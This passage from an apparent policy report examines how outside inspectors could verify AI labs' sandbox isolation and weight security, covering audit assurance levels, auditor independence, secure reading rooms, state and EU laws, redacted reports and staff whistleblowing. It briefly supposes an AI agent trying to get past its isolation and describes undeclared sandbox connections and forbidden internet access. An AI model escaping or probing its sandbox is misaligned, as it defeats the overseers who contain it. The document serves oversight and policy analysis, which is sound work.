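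| AAL-2 | Months; samples of logs, records of computing use, past incidents, interviews across departments | Practice matches policy in the areas the auditor sampled | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to models and authority to examine any system or decision | The company is very probably not cutting corners or hiding anything major | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; short-notice visits to buildings, hardware attestation, several independent teams | The company is not deceiving the auditors, even if it has the means and motive to try | Several million dollars a year |

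Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They describe the costs as loose estimates. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR, and would benefit if audits became routine.

METR's visit to OpenAI does not match any single level in the scheme. It lasted six days, which is shorter than even an AAL-1 audit, but the access to raw transcripts and the interviews with researchers were closer to AAL-2.

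An AAL-1 auditor checking isolation would mostly read the lab's description of it. An AAL-2 auditor would have found the open connection at Irregular only if the sample included that environment, and Irregular's machines did not belong to the lab. Auditors visit buildings only at AAL-4, which seems too high a level for checking isolation to begin in person. Tracing a cable or trying to open a web page from a sandbox requires no new technology, and a lab could allow both in an AAL-2 audit next month. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already hire specialists to attack their networks, and want the lead auditor to see the results.

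They also say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. So if a lab keeps an inspector away from the package server, the inspector should report that the sandbox's isolation is unconfirmed and not rely on the lab's assurances.

### Who pays, and who is left to hire

An auditor who hopes for another contract next year has a reason to be lenient, even if the lab is forbidden from paying more for a favourable result. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated trouble in other industries. From AAL-3 upwards, they want somebody other than the lab to pay the auditor.

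Some professions question an auditor's independence once a single client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An auditor that works only for frontier AI labs would struggle to stay below that because there are so few.

There are also few experts. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), lists where its contributors have gone since working on it. One writer is now at Anthropic, an adviser is at OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, to which labs must report serious incidents. These moves show how hard it would be to impose long waiting periods between working for a lab and inspecting one, though they don't show that any of the contributors was biased. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent lab employees could do narrow technical jobs in an audit without leading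 it.

Inspectors may be easier to find for isolation than for other parts of an audit. Someone who has spent ten years testing bank networks can check a firewall, trace a cable or run a boundary test, and probably owns no shares in an AI company. An AI specialist would still have to explain how an agent might try to get past the isolation.

### How an inspector can avoid becoming a leak

An inspector who learns exactly how a lab protects its weights becomes a target for people who want to steal them. The outsiders who accessed Claude Mythos Preview in April reportedly used the credentials of someone who worked for an evaluation contractor.

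*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the dangers of giving evaluators different kinds of access. The report comes from RUSI, a British defence think tank, and draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. The report does not cover government inspectors, and its ratings are expert judgements that it calls indicative.

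Permission to read the weights carries a high risk of theft. Access to the servers and network that run the model carries a medium risk of theft, but a high risk that somebody will steal the evaluator's credentials or that the access will outlast the evaluation. Hurel and colleagues consider this kind of access the hardest to detect and revoke.

An inspector checking isolation needs to know about the network but rarely needs the weights, so the lab can withhold them without weakening the inspection and focus on securing the inspector's accounts. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, physical security keys, recorded sessions, and a check of the evaluator's own security before the work starts. Giving the inspector no account would be safer still, and for most of the tests in this reference, the inspector can choose a machine and watch an employee type the commands.

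The recommended contract terms include a duty to destroy data after the inspection, which could leave the inspector with nothing to compare against on the next visit. The inspector could solve most of this problem by keeping a fingerprint of the firewall's settings, and a lab should have little objection to that.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose that auditors examine material that can't leave the building in a SCIF, the type of secure room governments use for secret documents. Visitors hand over their phones at the door. The walls block sound and radio, guards control the entrance, and staff regularly search the room for hidden devices. Inside, an auditor could work freely, even with a full copy of the weights. A cheaper alternative is a locked-down laptop that displays data held elsewhere and has no USB ports or printer connection.

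Both arrangements limit the auditor to what a person can read and remember. At RAND's estimate of 100 bits per second, an auditor who read for eight hours would take in at most 360 kilobytes. Reading the smallest useful portion of the 2-terabyte example model would take more than 300 years without sleep. But a network diagram fits on one page, and a good engineer could redraw it from memory that evening. The room therefore protects weights far better than it protects knowledge of the lab's defences. To protect that knowledge, the lab could divide the work among inspectors so that none sees the whole system, a practice that Brundage and colleagues report from other fields.

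Volkov and colleagues leave the drawbacks of such rooms to later work, including how much more slowly an auditor would work in one. They suggest placing the rooms in universities and in cities with many AI companies. Auditors could read logs and policies there, but they would have to test isolation where the equipment is.

A lab that runs the room or supplies the laptop can see what interests the inspector. If the inspector spends a morning on the web cache, the lab may clean it up before the inspection ends. Brundage and colleagues therefore want inspection environments that prevent the lab from observing or influencing the tests. They cite trials by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute of a system, run in secure hardware, that protects both sides' secrets, though the trials used only small models that were not in commercial use. Until such systems can handle larger commercial models,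 the inspector can hide what interests them by asking for twenty things and examining only three.

### What the law requires

By December 2026, several governments had rules on how AI companies describe or check their security, but none of the laws in the table includes a test for isolation.

| Law or code | Status | What it asks of labs on isolation | Who can check the isolation itself |
|---|---|---|---|
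| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | It requires no audit |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Nothing new | A state-approved verifier, if a lab chooses to hire one |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted and since amended | Publish a similar framework | It requires no audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Publish a similar framework and follow it | A yearly auditor, though the law prescribes no test |
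| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in 2026 | Nothing | Nobody yet; it orders a study of licensing auditors |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Protect the most capable models and the equipment they run on | The European Commission has access to models; signatories arrange tests of their own networks |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, set the pattern for the other states. Singer and colleagues describe its approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. On isolation, the law relies more on trust than on verification. The lab has to publish a description of how it secures its weights, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't follow its framework. But the law does not provide for anyone to inspect the network, so the attorney general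 would have to learn of any fault another way.

California's SB 813 is about who counts as a competent verifier. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which the governor approved on 9 September. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for "independent verification organizations" and the rules for suspending them, for example over conflicts of interest or lapses in their own cybersecurity. The law expressly does not require developers to hire one. If somebody sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit under these standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This may encourage some labs to pay for an audit.

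AB 1405, its companion, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive. It also bans anyone not on the register from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that worked on these bills. The group expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study there goes as planned.

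### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first state to require a yearly independent audit of large AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act otherwise closely follows the California and New York laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither state has an equivalent audit requirement. The Illinois audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

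The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the state senate requires a lab to write, publish and comply with a framework, and an auditor to check whether it has done so. If the lab promises in its framework that sandboxes used for hacking tests have no internet access, the auditor has a clear reason to try to connect from one. A lab that promises only "appropriate security measures" will have an easier audit because there is very little to test, though the public can spot the vagueness by reading the framework.

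The auditor gets all "materials reasonably necessary" for the job. This wording clearly covers documents, but less clearly covers a test on a live system or a visit to an outside testing company such as Irregular. The lab may require the auditor to do all reading on its premises, and may restrict notes and copies.

The act also forbids materially false statements about how a lab manages catastrophic risk, unless the lab made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Anthropic sincerely believed that the machines at Irregular were offline, so a false statement based on that belief would probably be excused if the belief was also reasonable. A lab that had never tested whether the machines were offline might find it harder to argue that its belief was reasonable.

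Incident reports will miss many failures of isolation. Under the act, theft of model weights has to be reported as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company the audit covers. The maximum for each later violation is $3 million.

The lab chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. California's SB 813 also allows the company being assessed to pay. Both states have adopted the arrangement that Brundage and colleagues consider insufficient.

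### The European Union and Washington

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Most of the detail is in a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", sometimes including access to a model's internal workings, but the code doesn't define appropriate access. These evaluators mainly study what a model can do, so they could complete their work without inspecting security controls such as firewalls.

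The code's security commitments are more relevant. Signatories must plan for insiders as well as outside attackers. The suggested measures include independent security reviews where a company's own expertise falls short, and frequent mock attacks on networks and buildings. A company may use other measures that achieve the same aim. The reviews and mock attacks come closer to testing isolation than anything in the American state laws, but the company still arranges them.

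The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. Stan reports that the EU appointed 60 such experts in June 2026. The AI Act lets the Commission request access to the model, including its source code, through technical means. That provision does not mention entering a data centre, so the experts might be able to read the software that is supposed to isolate a model but not see what its server is plugged into.

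Congress has not passed a law requiring audits of AI labs. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes growing calls from policymakers, industry and advocates for outside assessment, but warns that measuring AI systems reliably is still an open problem. This problem applies more to measuring a model's dangerous abilities than to checking its network connection.

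In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An unsealed sandbox alone would probably not meet that standard. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that part, so its effect on the Illinois audit is uncertain. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A pause would need inspectors too, for the same reasons a treaty would.

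### What the public gets to read

Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a shorter or redacted version. The Illinois text is roughly similar, requiring the lab to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The lab may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

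The lab makes the redactions, and even state officials who request a copy get a redacted one. METR stated whether the redacted parts mattered. The text doesn't require an auditor to do this, but an auditor could insist on it in the contract.

An inspector can publish the inspection date, the kinds of system covered, the tests performed and the requests the lab refused without helping an attacker much. Once the lab has closed any undeclared connections, the inspector can also publish how many there were and how long each had been open. Some details deserve protection, such as the address of a server or the model of an encryption device. But if a report contains only an overall verdict, readers cannot tell whether the inspector tested a sandbox by trying to get out of it or only read a policy about sandboxes.

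### Staff as witnesses

Employees often know about a fault before any inspector does. An internal team at OpenAI saw forbidden internet access in May 2026, about two months before the company disclosed it. Talking to the right engineer for half an hour can save an inspector weeks of testing, but only if the engineer can speak without losing their job.

The Illinois text protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. A large lab must also let them report anonymously and send them monthly updates on its response. California's SB 53 protects a similar group. A network technician who notices an unexplained cable might not be covered by these protections,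 though the Illinois text leaves the state's general whistleblower law in place for other employees.

Outside evaluators are not on the list of people these employees may report to. This protection would cover a safety researcher who told the Illinois attorney general about an open connection, but not one who told only METR.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter,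 the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from the public statements which account is right. The two are partly compatible, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid. Either way, other employees have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that involved an outside evaluator. Some will be more careful with the next evaluator, so inspectors are likely to get shorter answers.

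Before a visit, the inspector can ask the lab to state in writing what staff may discuss and to send that statement to everyone who might be interviewed. The inspector should choose whom to interview and speak to them without a manager present. The inspector should also interview enough people that their comments can't easily be traced to them, because in a team of five even an anonymous quotation may identify the speaker. If an engineer mentions an undeclared line, the inspector can trace the cable and publish what it connects to without mentioning the conversation.
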